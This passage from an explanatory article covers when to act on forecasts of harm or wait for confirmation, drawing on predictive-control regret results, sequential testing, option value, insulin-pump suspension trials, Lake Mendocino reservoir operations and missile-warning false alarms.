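| 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

With exact forecasts, a forecast horizon of four steps keeps total regret below 1 over a run of a thousand steps, and a horizon of eight steps does so over a million. Yu and colleagues show more generally that the horizon needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length of the run.

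With the worsening forecasts, a two-step horizon is best. Adding a step helps only if the forecast error for that step has a smaller variance than the disturbance itself. The error for the third step has a standard deviation of 1.6, so the controller does better to assume no disturbance there. Ignoring distant forecasts is a crude remedy, though. If the controller weighted each forecast by its accuracy, which a single λ for the whole horizon doesn't allow, a longer horizon would never do harm in this example.

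The discount f limits the damage from errors in distant forecasts. In the example, each step further ahead counts 0.38 times as much as the one before, so the harm eventually fades unless the errors grow by a factor of more than about 2.6 per step. Errors can compound faster than that in a very sensitive model.

*On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2021) proves a general regret bound with the same two effects. One part is proportional to the total squared size of the disturbances (plus the starting deviation) and shrinks exponentially as the forecast horizon grows. The other is a sum of the squared forecast errors within the horizon, with exponentially less weight on errors in more distant forecasts. A long horizon is therefore best when disturbances are large and predictable, and a short one is best when they are mild and the forecasts are poor.

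Poor forecasts sometimes matter little. In *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026), random errors of 30% in forecasts of solar power and electricity demand raised a battery controller's regret by only 3.75%. The controller observed the battery's true charge and replanned at every step. The errors also averaged zero, so they tended to cancel out, unlike a constant bias.

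### When longer horizons made control worse

Nguyen (2025), in *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control*, tested horizons of 10 to 100 steps in a simulated linear system that changed over time. When only the disturbance forecasts contained errors, longer horizons usually helped. But at the highest noise level, regret was lowest at 20 steps and higher, with some fluctuation, from 30 to 100. The shortest horizon, 10 steps, did worst at every noise level.

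In a second set of runs, the controller's estimates of the system's dynamics and the costs also contained errors. Once the noise strength reached 0.2, the controller diverged. Nguyen traces this to errors in the estimated cost of acting. A controller that greatly underestimates this cost chooses larger and larger actions.

Nguyen then trained a neural network to predict the disturbances, dynamics and costs, and measured the regret at different stages of its training:

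| Training steps | Horizon 10 | Horizon 20 | Horizon 50 | Horizon 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 727 | 3,073 | 10 million | 260 billion |
| 100 | 28 | 32 | 35 | 35 |
| 500 | 53 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| 50,000 | 36 | 2.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With the barely trained network, each increase in the horizon made control far worse. With the fully trained network, a horizon of 50 steps cut regret by more than 99% compared with 10 steps. A developer who chose the best horizon early in training would therefore have chosen badly for the finished model.

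The short horizon may not fully explain why results were poor at 10 steps even with a well-trained network. Every controller with a limited horizon has to assign a value to the state it reaches at the end. Nguyen suspects that the value used here was short-sighted, because it was based on the next point on the path and not on where the path went afterwards. The proofs by Yu and Zhang and their colleagues use an end value chosen to suit the system, and short horizons do less harm there.

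### What if the model is wrong or the action is irreversible?

The divergence in Nguyen's second set of runs shows a limit of this approach. In *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022) prove guarantees that hold for errors of any size in disturbance forecasts, but only for "sufficiently small" errors in the dynamics or costs. This fits the earlier finding that a wrong forecast of an outside disturbance cannot destabilise a linear system, while a wrong model of the agent's own influence can.

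Learning λ also depends on knowing the dynamics. In the scalar system, the controller can calculate each past disturbance as w(t) = x(t+1) − a·x(t) − u(t) and compare it with the forecast. If it uses a = 1 when the true value is 1.2, its estimate of each disturbance includes an extra 0.2·x(t). This error depends on the controller's earlier actions, so the comparison no longer measures only the quality of the forecasts. A lower λ reduces the influence of bad forecasts but does not correct the error in a, which also affects the choice of feedback gain.

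Computation also becomes harder outside linear systems. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) notes that finding the best plan from several steps of perfect forecasts can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This result applies to decision problems in which the controller learns in advance where each possible action would lead. Even with perfect forecasts, a controller may therefore have to plan fewer steps ahead or accept an approximate plan.

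The guarantees also limit total cost over a run, which is a poor measure of safety when a single mistake can be irreversible. With squared costs, one deviation of 10 counts the same as a hundred deviations of 1. The system can recover from both, but not from a patient's death or a burst dam. A controller that learns λ is also most exposed to a bad forecast after a long run of good ones, when λ is near 1, and it can reduce λ only after the bad forecast has affected its action. When a decision arises only once, the controller has no past errors to learn from, and a surgeon deciding whether to remove an organ can't halve the risk by setting λ to 0.5. The agent must then choose between acting on the forecast now and waiting for more evidence.

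## When should preemptive action wait for confirmation?

Waiting for confirmation saves the cost of intervening against threats that turn out to be false. In return, the agent intervenes later against real threats, when it can usually prevent less of the harm, and it misses some of them altogether. To compare the two options, it needs estimates of these quantities:

- p is the chance that the predicted harm is real, given everything the agent knows so far.
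- H is the size of the harm.
- C is the cost of intervening, including any damage that the intervention does.
- e₀ is the share of the harm that acting now would prevent, and e₁ the share that acting after confirmation would prevent.
- s is the chance that further evidence would confirm a real threat, and f the chance that it would confirm a false one.

The expected costs are then

acting now: pH(1 − e₀) + C

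waiting: pH(1 − s·e₁) + C(ps + (1 − p)f)

An agent that acts now always incurs C, while one that waits incurs it only if the evidence confirms the threat, which happens with probability ps + (1 − p)f.

Suppose a forecast gives a 20% chance that a river will flood a warehouse and ruin stock worth 100. If the manager moves the stock upstairs now, 90% of it will survive a flood. The manager could wait for a reading from a gauge upstream, which would indicate a flood in 90% of cases when one is coming and 5% of cases when none is, but waiting would leave time to save only 70% of the stock.

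| | Moving costs 10 | Moving costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 12 | 7 |
| Wait for the gauge | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| Do nothing | 20 | 20 |

Waiting raises the expected flood damage by 5.4, from 2 to 7.4. It also avoids the move 78% of the time, which saves 7.8 on average if moving costs 10 but only 3.9 if it costs 5. The manager should therefore wait if moving costs more than about 6.9. If moving costs 5, even a perfect gauge would only bring the expected total cost of waiting down to 7, the same as acting now.

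Whether to wait also depends on p. If moving costs 10, the manager should act now when p is above 27% and wait when it is between 1% and 27%. Below 1%, a flood is too unlikely to justify moving, even after confirmation. Acting now is better than doing nothing whenever p is above 11%, so a manager who compared only those two options would act too early when p is between 11% and 27%.

The manager may also be able to make waiting safer. If packing the stock into crates today would raise the share saved after confirmation from 70% to 85%, it would cut the expected cost of waiting by 2.7, not counting the cost of packing. If moving costs 5, waiting would then cost 5.8 plus the cost of packing, and would be the best option if packing cost less than 1.2.

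### Rare events and false alarms

Small errors in p do little harm, because they change the manager's choice only when both options have about the same expected cost. A large error can be expensive, however. If the manager believes p is 30% when it is really 1%, and moves the stock at a cost of 10, the expected cost is 10.1 instead of about 1.

One easy error is to confuse a detector's accuracy with the chance that its warning is true. Suppose an event occurs in 1 case out of 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of real events and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other cases. In 100,000 cases there are 100 real events, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives 999 false alarms in the remaining 99,900 cases. Only 99 of its 1,098 warnings are true, so any one warning has about a 9% chance of being true.

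Suppose a second detector, equally accurate and with independent errors, checks those 1,098 cases. It confirms about 98 of the real events and 10 of the false alarms, so a confirmed case has a 91% chance of being a real event. With the warehouse's figures and a moving cost of 10, the average cost would be 10.9 for acting on the first warning alone, 9.0 for ignoring it, and 3.8 for waiting for the second detector.

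Most of this benefit depends on the detectors making independent errors. Two smoke detectors outside the same bathroom will both respond to steam from the shower, so the second adds little to the first. Suppose a certain share of the first detector's false alarms have a cause that always sets off the second as well, and the second has its usual 1% chance of a false alarm in the rest:

| Share of false alarms with a shared cause | Chance of a real event after two warnings |
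|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

If 50% of false alarms had a cause that sets off every detector, waiting for the second warning would lead to a loss of 8.3, barely better than ignoring the first. More detectors with the same weakness hardly help. If the share is 10%, a third warning raises the chance of a real event only from 47% to 49%.

The f in the rule is therefore the chance that the second detector confirms a threat when the first has already raised a false alarm, which can be many times higher than the second detector's overall false alarm rate. Running the same forecasting model again on the same data confirms nothing, and two models trained on the same records may have the same gaps. The gauge gives the warehouse manager better confirmation because it measures water in the river, while the forecast may depend on a prediction of rain.

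An agent can estimate f by checking how often the second source agrees with false alarms from the first. This requires a record of known false alarms, which the agent will not have if it has always acted on its warnings, because acting erases the evidence of whether they were false.

### When to stop gathering evidence

Evidence often arrives gradually, so the agent has to decide how much is enough. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald (1945) proposed that the investigator first decide what risk of each kind of mistake to accept, then collect cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose between the two courses.

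In this test, the agent keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. After each reading, it multiplies the ratio by the probability of that reading if the threat is real, divided by its probability if the threat is false. The agent treats the threat as real once the ratio reaches about s/f and dismisses it once the ratio falls to about (1 − s)/(1 − f), with s and f defined as in the act-or-wait rule. Between these limits, it keeps taking readings. If the agent wants to confirm 95% of real threats (s = 0.95) and only 5% of false ones (f = 0.05), the limits are 19 and 1/19.

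Suppose each reading is high 55% of the time if the threat is real and 45% of the time if it is not. A high reading then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.22, and a low one divides it by the same amount. The agent stops when one kind of reading outnumbers the other by 15, which takes about 136 readings on average. A test that fixes the number of readings in advance would need about 280 to be equally accurate. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer readings on average, whether or not the threat is real.

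The ratio measures only the new evidence, so the limits must also account for the base rate. If only 1 threat in 1,000 is real, and a test confirms 95% of real threats and 5% of false ones, about 98% of the threats it confirms will be false. The two independent detectors did much better because their warnings had a combined ratio of about 9,800.

Further readings are useful only if they could change the decision. Once the manager has waited, moving the stock at a cost of 10 is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 14%. If that chance is now 60% and the one remaining reading could change it only to 55% or 65%, the manager has no reason to wait.

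Wald's limits stay the same however long the test lasts, which suits a problem without a deadline. Preemption usually has a deadline, because at some point the harm arrives or becomes impossible to prevent. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu prove that under a deadline the best limits move towards each other over time and eventually meet. Their model penalizes the agent for each unit of delay, for a wrong choice and for missing the deadline, and the agent may know only roughly when the deadline will come.

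The limits narrow as the deadline approaches because fewer readings are left to change the agent's choice. With the 55% and 45% readings above and equal penalties for both mistakes, one last reading can change the choice only if the agent's belief is between about 45% and 55%. If many readings remain, the agent could sensibly keep looking even when its belief is 70%. In Frazier and Yu's simulations, agents that are less certain about the deadline should accept weaker evidence earlier.

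As a deadline approaches, an agent needs less evidence to act on a threat but also less evidence to dismiss it, so it shouldn't always act when time runs out. When one mistake is worse than the other, as in the warehouse example, the thresholds for acting and dismissing should meet at the probability where acting and not acting have the same expected loss. If that probability is 14% and the agent's estimate at the deadline is 5%, it should do nothing.

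Frazier and Yu also identify exceptions. If the penalty for missing the deadline is smaller than the expected penalty for a guess, the agent may do better to demand more evidence as time passes. Their proof also doesn't cover cases where the deadline is likely to come either very soon or much later. For example, a manager who expects a flood either tonight or next week has less reason to hurry if tonight passes without one.

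Tests can take an unpredictable amount of time or money. In *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation*, Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025) study agents that can abandon a test without a result once it has used a set amount of either. Suppose a test takes one hour nine times out of ten and 100 hours otherwise. An agent that always waits for the result needs 10.9 hours on average. One that gives up after an hour and starts again needs only about 1.1 hours per result, if the attempts are independent. This works only if the time or money used builds up while the test is running, so Vershinin and colleagues separately analyse the case where the agent learns the total after the result.

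### Irreversible actions

An irreversible intervention prevents the agent from using what it learns later. Claude Henry and, separately, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) showed in 1974 how to account for that loss. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version, in which someone chooses between developing a piece of land now and deciding later.

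Suppose the owner of a forest can log it this year or next. Logging would bring in 100 in later years, plus 10 this year if it starts now. The standing forest is worth nothing this year. In later years it will be worth either 180 or nothing, with equal probability, and the owner will know which by next year. Logging now yields 110, and committing now to preserve the forest forever yields 90 on average. An owner who compares only these two options will log, but waiting yields 140 on average, because the owner can then keep the forest if it is worth 180 and log it otherwise.

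Arrow and Fisher called the value that the simple comparison leaves out quasi-option value. If A is the later value of developing and B the later value of preserving, it equals

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E means the average over what might happen. The first term is what the owner can expect by choosing after learning the truth, 140 in the example. The second is what they can expect by choosing on present averages, which is 100. The difference, 40, can't be negative, because an owner who learns more can always make the same choice as before. It is zero if waiting teaches the owner nothing, and OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about ignorance that further information cannot resolve: there is then nothing to gain by delay.

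Acting at once can be right even when the action is irreversible. If logging this year brought in 50 instead of 10, logging at once would yield 150 and beat waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never denied this. Fisher and Hanemann also agree with a critic, the economist A. Myrick Freeman, that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured decision analysis, not a separate benefit to add to it. The act-or-wait rule already lets the agent decide after seeing the evidence, so an agent that uses it should not add a bonus for keeping its options open.

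There is little evidence of how large this value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, people would have accepted an immediate improvement only at a large discount, more than 75% of what they would pay on average, because it meant giving up a year of learning. The survey had only 158 respondents.

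Sometimes an agent can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. That strengthens the case for some action, but a few exploratory wells may be enough. They think research can answer most questions about environmental damage without any development.

### When inaction is irreversible

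Failing to act can be irreversible, whereas the argument for delay assumes that doing nothing keeps both options open. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, give the example of a lake polluted by nutrients. The nutrients feed algae, which sink and release them again, so the lake stays murky long after the pollution stops. Trout may never come back, because another species has taken their place.

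Suppose that treating the sewage costs 30 a year, and that the lake will recover only if treatment starts now and continues for two years. The restored lake will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and the authority will find out which after the first year. If the authority commits to both years now, it loses 10 on average, because it spends 60 on a lake with an average value of 50. If it treats the sewage for a year and continues only if the lake turns out to be valuable, it gains 5 on average. The chance to learn the lake's value is therefore a reason to act immediately, because the lake can't recover if treatment is delayed until the value is known.

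Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if the decision-maker expects that, unless it acts in that period, acting later will never be worthwhile, whatever it learns. In a critical period, the prospect of learning always strengthens the case for acting. In the warehouse example, a critical period would make e₁ zero. With a moving cost of 10, the manager could only act now, at an expected cost of 12, or do nothing, at an expected cost of 20.

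Whether a period is critical depends on values as well as physical facts. Losing the trout might not matter much if people care mainly about clean water. A steel mill on the shore could physically become a bowling alley later, but converting it may never be profitable.

If the damage becomes permanent only after a further delay, the prospect of learning can favour either acting now or waiting. The authority could let pollution continue for a year, learn something and still act in time. Fisher and Hanemann suspect that information is usually worth more to an authority that has already acted, but they leave the question to case studies.

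Acting and waiting can also both be irreversible. The OECD's example is climate change, where societies can't recover the money they spend on preventing warming and can't undo some of the warming if they wait. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle that involves paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. This is good advice for the forest, where the status quo is safe, but at the lake it would let pollution continue and destroy the option that the premium is meant to protect.

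A useful question when deciding whether to wait is how far a similar action later could still achieve similar benefits with similarly little harm. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes this question and describes how benefits may shrink gradually or disappear altogether when a window of opportunity closes.

### An experiment in which waiting raised costs

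Circumstances can also change while the agent waits, leaving it with strong evidence about a situation that no longer exists. *Allostatic Control Systems* (Nguy, 2026) tested this in a simulation of controllers that adjust their own targets. Nguy preregistered the hypotheses and analysis before producing the results.

In each run, a controller received scores for 4,000 cases and acted on the cases that scored above a threshold. The penalty was 1 for acting on a false case and 2 for missing a real one. The share of real cases was 35% for the first 1,000, then 15%, 65% and 35%, so the best threshold changed three times. The controller learned whether a case was real three-quarters of the time, after an average delay of about 50 cases. Every 50 cases, it could move its threshold by up to 0.01.

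One controller grouped the cases into batches of 50 and used a batch to adjust its threshold only after at least 70% of its outcomes were known. It took the oldest usable batch first, used each batch once, and discarded batches that became too old. The comparison controller used the same formula but applied it to the most recent outcomes available.

Waiting for mature evidence raised the average cost by 1.51%, although the preregistered hypothesis was that waiting would lower it by at least 3%. The waiting controller did worse in 71 of 100 paired runs and better in 24. A fixed threshold also did better than the waiting controller.

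The likely reason is late correction. After the first change, the waiting controller failed to get close to the new best threshold before the next change in 94 of the 100 runs, compared with 81 for the other controller. Nguy also calculated how an imaginary controller would do if it moved at the same limited speed but knew the best threshold, either immediately or after a fixed lag:

| Lag (cases) | Reduction in cost relative to the comparison controller |
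|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 50 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 1.6% |
| 150 | −0.1% |
| 200 | −1.8% |

The right answer was no use if it came 150 cases late. A typical batch did not have enough known outcomes until about 200 cases after it began, and 16% of batches could never have enough.

Nguy proposes a timing condition for this kind of waiting:

T_r ≤ T_m < T_e

T_r is how long the system takes to settle after the agent changes something, T_m is how long the evidence takes to mature, and T_e is how long the environment stays the same. If T_m is shorter than T_r, the agent may mistake the effects of its own last change for a change in the environment. If T_m is longer than T_e, the evidence is out of date before the agent can use it.

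Nguy describes this as a screening rule, not a guarantee, and the experiment shows why. The condition on T_e held, since the evidence matured in about 200 cases and the environment stayed the same for 1,000. But the controller had to adjust its threshold in small steps, and moving it from the best value for the first period to the best value for the second took at least six steps, or about 300 cases. Nguy suggests that future tests measure the whole time from an outcome to an effective correction.

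The experiment tested several rules together, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from waiting for mature evidence and how much from using the oldest batch first. The result also depended on the setting. When the share of real cases changed every 100 cases, the waiting controller's cost was 0.6% lower than the comparison controller's, but a fixed threshold did better than both.

These results all come from one synthetic setting, in which controllers revised a threshold after learning outcomes. The controllers did not forecast a harm and decide whether to prevent it, so the 1.51% is not an estimate of the loss from waiting for confirmation before acting preemptively. That loss depends on how quickly e₁ falls while the agent waits, which differs between a flood, a disease and an attack.

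## How do insulin pumps, reservoirs and missile warning handle unconfirmed forecasts?

Researchers can measure how quickly the chance to prevent harm disappears while an insulin pump waits to confirm a forecast. Engineers can estimate this for a reservoir, but for a nuclear attack, people can only reason about it.

### Insulin pumps that stop early

A person with type 1 diabetes produces no insulin and needs doses of it to control blood sugar (glucose). An insulin pump delivers a small continuous dose under the skin, with larger doses at meals. Too much insulin makes blood glucose fall below its safe range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl), and a severe low can cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death. Alarms are not enough to prevent lows at night, and *Prevention of Nocturnal Hypoglycemia Using Predictive Alarm Algorithms and Insulin Pump Suspension* (Buckingham, Chase and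 colleagues, 2010) cites an earlier study in which 71% of young people did not respond to the alarms.

An insulin pump that stops only when its sensor detects low blood glucose can shorten the low but not prevent it, as Vettoretti and Facchinetti (2019) explain in *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*. Insulin already under the skin keeps entering the blood, and in one study the blood insulin level peaked an hour after a dose.

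Some insulin pumps act on a forecast. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* describes the rule in one commercial model, the MiniMed 640G. The user sets a low glucose limit, and the pump stops delivering insulin when glucose is less than 70 mg/dl above that limit and is forecast to be no more than 20 mg/dl above it in 30 minutes. With a limit of 60 mg/dl, the pump stops when glucose is under 130 and is forecast to fall to about 80 or less.

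Buckingham and colleagues tested how many algorithms should have to predict low glucose before an insulin pump is stopped. Five algorithms read the same glucose sensor, and each predicted whether glucose would fall below 80 mg/dL within 35 minutes. The patients spent a night in hospital. For the first ten, staff stopped the pump when three algorithms predicted a low. For the next 16, they required only two.

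| Votes required | Nights without a low | Predicted lows prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 60% | 71% |
| Two of five | 75% | 84% |

The two columns differ because some patients had several predicted lows in one night. The third vote came an average of 12 minutes after the second, which used up about a third of the 35-minute warning. In an earlier study by the same group, glucose kept falling for an average of 75 minutes after the pump stopped, so the delay plausibly mattered.

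The comparison is weak evidence for the two-vote rule, though. If the number of votes made no difference, a gap in nights at least this large in favour of two votes would occur by chance about a third of the time. The researchers did not assign patients to the two rules at random, and they changed the rule for restarting insulin during the second series.

The researchers had also deliberately caused the lows by raising the continuous insulin dose during the night. When they did this without stopping the pump, 13 of 14 patients had a low. If almost every night would bring a low, a third vote can prevent few false alarms. The experiment shows the harm of waiting for that vote when a low is nearly always coming, but not how often the two-vote rule would stop the pump needlessly on an ordinary night.

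The main cause of failure was sensor error, which requiring more votes could not have fixed either. When stopping the pump failed to prevent low blood glucose, the sensor had been reading an average of 18 mg/dl above the true blood value, compared with 4 mg/dl when it succeeded. All five algorithms used that sensor, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. A finger-prick test at bedtime would have been a better check, and Buckingham and colleagues suggest using one to correct the sensor when the two disagree.

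The group later replaced the five algorithms with a Kalman filter, which estimates glucose and its rate of change from noisy readings. The first version predicted glucose 70 minutes ahead. In a home study reported by Vettoretti and Facchinetti, the share of nights with lows fell from 26% to 19%, but average morning glucose rose from 125 to 158. The group then cut the horizon to 30 minutes, restarted insulin as soon as glucose began to rise, and ruled out stopping the pump when glucose was above 230. With these changes, the share of nights with lows fell from 30% to 16%, and morning glucose rose only from 133 to 144. The shorter horizon probably helped by reducing false alarms, but its effect can't be separated from that of the other changes.

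### What the home trials found

*A Randomized Trial of a Home System to Reduce Nocturnal Hypoglycemia* (Maahs, Calhoun and colleagues, 2014) tested the revised system on 45 people aged 15 to 45 for about 42 nights each. A bedside computer randomly switched the system on or off each night, and participants did not know whether it was on.

| Share of nights or mornings | System off | System on |
|---|---|---|
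| At least one reading of 60 or lower | 33% | 21% |
| Readings of 60 or lower for more than two hours | 11% | 3% |
| Morning glucose above 180 | 21% | 27% |
| Morning glucose above 250 | 6% | 6% |

Per 100 nights, the system reduced the number of nights with low glucose by 12 and increased the number of mornings with high glucose by six. On those two counts alone, it was worth using if a night with low glucose is more than half as bad as a morning with high glucose. The system also reduced long periods of low glucose, which strengthens the case because, as Buckingham and colleagues note, the shortest recorded period of very low glucose before a seizure was two and a quarter hours.

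The system stopped the pump far more often than it needed to. It did so at least once on 76% of nights, but glucose fell to 60 on only 33% of the nights without the system. On more than half of the nights when it stopped the pump, then, glucose would not have fallen to 60 even if the pump had kept running. Even if a reading of 70 counts as a low, at least four in ten of those nights were false alarms. These estimates are possible only because the trial left the system off on randomly chosen nights.

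Insulin's delayed action also affected the results, because the system could not remove insulin that the patient had taken before switching it on. In the first three hours, lows occurred on 14% of nights with the system and 18% of nights without it. Among nights with no lows in those hours, 8% with the system and 18% without it had one later.

The trial compared the predictive system with no automatic stop, because the pump's ordinary automatic stop was also off on the nights when the system was off. It did not compare acting on a forecast with acting on a detected low. Some of the benefit might have come from responding to measured glucose, since the predictive system also stopped the pump whenever glucose reached 70. Maahs and colleagues also chose people who had lows fairly often. They measured lows with the same sensor that controlled the pump, which they say could slightly exaggerate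 the effect.

A second 42-night trial, *Predictive low-glucose insulin suspension reduces duration of nocturnal hypoglycemia in children* (2015), found similar benefits at younger ages. The share of the night spent with glucose below 70 mg/dL fell from 10.1% to 4.6% in children aged 11 to 14, and from 6.2% to 3.1% in those aged 4 to 10. Average morning glucose rose from 159 to 176 mg/dL in the older children. The younger children's average rose by 4 mg/dL, which could have been chance.

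### Why a two-hour limit tolerates false alarms

A pump can be wrong this often and still be safe because each mistake is small. In the trial by Maahs and colleagues, the pump could stop delivering insulin for at most 120 minutes in any 150, and for at most three hours in a night. The median total stoppage was 71 minutes. After a false alarm, glucose drifts upwards and the patient can correct it with insulin in the morning.

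The serious danger of stopping insulin is ketoacidosis, in which acids called ketones build up in the blood. Buckingham and colleagues cite several studies in which stopping the pump for up to two hours did not cause a significant build-up. In the home trial, blood ketones were raised on fewer than 1% of mornings, whether the system had been on or off.

The limit on how long the pump can withhold insulin matters most when the sensor is wrong for a long time. A patient who sleeps on the sensor can make it read too low, and without the limit, the pump could withhold insulin all night. The limit makes the pump restart even if the forecast still predicts a low. This makes the pump slightly worse at handling long real lows, but the patient's safety no longer depends on the forecast being right.

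In the act-or-wait rule, the limit keeps C, the harm from intervening, low enough that a modest chance of a real low justifies stopping insulin. The stop still isn't strictly reversible, because the pump can't deliver the missed insulin when the body would have used it, but it can keep the shortage from growing by resuming delivery.

### A forecast that replaces a precaution

Lake Mendocino, in northern California, stores drinking water and protects land along the Russian River from floods. These purposes conflict because stored water takes up the space needed to hold floodwater. *Final Viability Assessment Preview & Results of WY 2020 Interim Operations* (Jasperse, 2020) lists a water supply pool of 68,400 acre-feet and a flood pool of 48,100 acre-feet. An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.

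The US Army Corps of Engineers decides how much water to release when a reservoir rises into its flood pool. Under its old rules, from the 1950s, operators had to release that water to make room for the next storm, even if no storm was on the way. The Corps wrote the manuals for most western dams when forecasts were too unreliable to guide releases (Western States Water Council, 2026).

The old rule combined feedback on the water level with a standing precaution. It needed no forecast, but it treated every day of the flood season as though a large storm might be close. If no large storm came, the reservoir had lost water that people would need in summer.

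Forecast-informed reservoir operations let operators keep some of that water while the forecast is dry and release it when a storm approaches. Engineers first tried the idea in simulations using past forecasts. The Corps approved a real trial in November 2018 for the 2019 water year, which ran from October 2018 to September 2019 (Delaney, Konieczki and colleagues, 2020, *A Risk-Based Decision Support System for Flood Operations of Lake Mendocino*).

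Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) describes the first trial year, 2019, as relatively wet and the second, 2020, as the third driest in a 127-year record. In 2020 the forecasts allowed operators to store 19% more water, over 11,000 acre-feet, and the project's partners reported that they had managed the flood risk in both years.

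The 19% figure compares actual storage with modeled storage under the old rules. Unlike treating a patient, releasing water does not change the outcome that was forecast, so engineers can apply the old rules to the measured inflow and calculate what the water level would have been.

In October 2025 the Corps made the method permanent at Lake Mendocino. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, by CW3E, the Scripps research centre that helped develop the method, describes the lake as the first reservoir whose Corps manual formally authorises it. Operators may now hold up to 11,650 acre-feet in the flood pool based on the National Weather Service's five-day forecast of river flows, but they are not required to. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)*, a notice about the draft rules, specifies that the Corps's operators keep full control.

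### What five days and 11,650 acre-feet allow

Operators can reverse a decision to hold water back only if they have time to release it before the storm. Releasing 11,650 acre-feet over five days requires an average flow of about 33 cubic metres per second, on top of whatever is flowing into the lake. With only two days' notice, that figure would rise to about 83, and a large release just before a storm can add to flooding downstream. The forecast horizon therefore needs to be longer than the time it takes to release the water.

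If operators release the extra water for a storm that does not arrive, they lose only water that the old rules would have made them release anyway. If a storm arrives that nobody predicted, the reservoir has less empty space to hold the runoff than under the old rules. The extra water can fill at most about a quarter of the flood pool, which leaves 36,450 acre-feet free.

The final rule is simpler than the one the project's researchers first proposed. Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020), in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, recommended starting with a plan based partly on ensemble forecasts, which are sets of many possible futures. Under such a plan, operators release enough water to bring the forecast risk down to a set tolerance, as Delaney, Mendoza and colleagues describe in *Ensemble Flow Forecasts for Risk Based Reservoir Operations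 of Lake Mendocino*. The 2025 manual instead uses a single forecast, which gives no measure of its own uncertainty, so the fixed limit and the operators' judgement have to allow for that uncertainty.

The first winter under the new manual was drier than the one before. Sonoma Water's *Russian River Hydrologic & Water Quality Report* (2026) gives the lake's storage on 16 April as 84,036 acre-feet. Donald Seymour, an engineer at the agency, estimated that it would have been below 68,000 without the forecasts, according to a news summary by the Water Education Foundation. The gain was therefore at least 16,000 acre-feet, or about 24%. CW3E estimates the extra water from 2017 to March 2026 at about 54,500 acre-feet.

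Despite this gain, storage had fallen to 76,836 acre-feet by mid-July, according to Sonoma Water's *Current Water Supply Levels* (2026). In November the Corps closed both boat ramps, and The Mendocino Voice's *Army Corps closes both Lake Mendocino boat ramps as water drops* (2026) reported that the lake was more than 7 feet lower than a year earlier. Better use of forecasts lets operators keep more of the rain that falls, but it can't make up for a lack of rain.

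The evidence on water supply is stronger than the evidence on floods, because extra storage appears in most years and a dangerous forecasting failure would be rare. If such a failure had a 2% chance each winter, there would be an 85% chance of seeing none in the eight winters from 2019 to 2026. Simulations with old storms can extend the record, but the limit on extra storage is the main protection against a failure that nobody has seen yet.

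### Missile warning and two kinds of sensor

In missile warning, the first evidence of an attack would arrive after the attack had begun, so the forecast is that missiles are in flight and will strike. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less.

Infrared satellites can detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within a minute or so of launch. Ground radars can't detect a missile until it rises above their horizon, which for a land-based missile may leave only about 15 minutes before impact. American commanders look for agreement between satellites and radar before they treat a warning as confirmed. They call this dual phenomenology, because the sensors rely on different physical effects. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket flame to an infrared sensor, but it produces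 no radar echo. The requirement governs how much confidence officers place in a warning, but the president can order a launch without it.

Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart investigated two American false alarms in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack entered the live computer system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for warning, and screens at several command posts showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, found that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

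On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more seconds later. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. But NORAD had no sign of an attack, and the numbers displayed at different command posts followed no consistent pattern. The fault returned three days later. Engineers traced it to a single failed chip in the communications equipment, which had inserted digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

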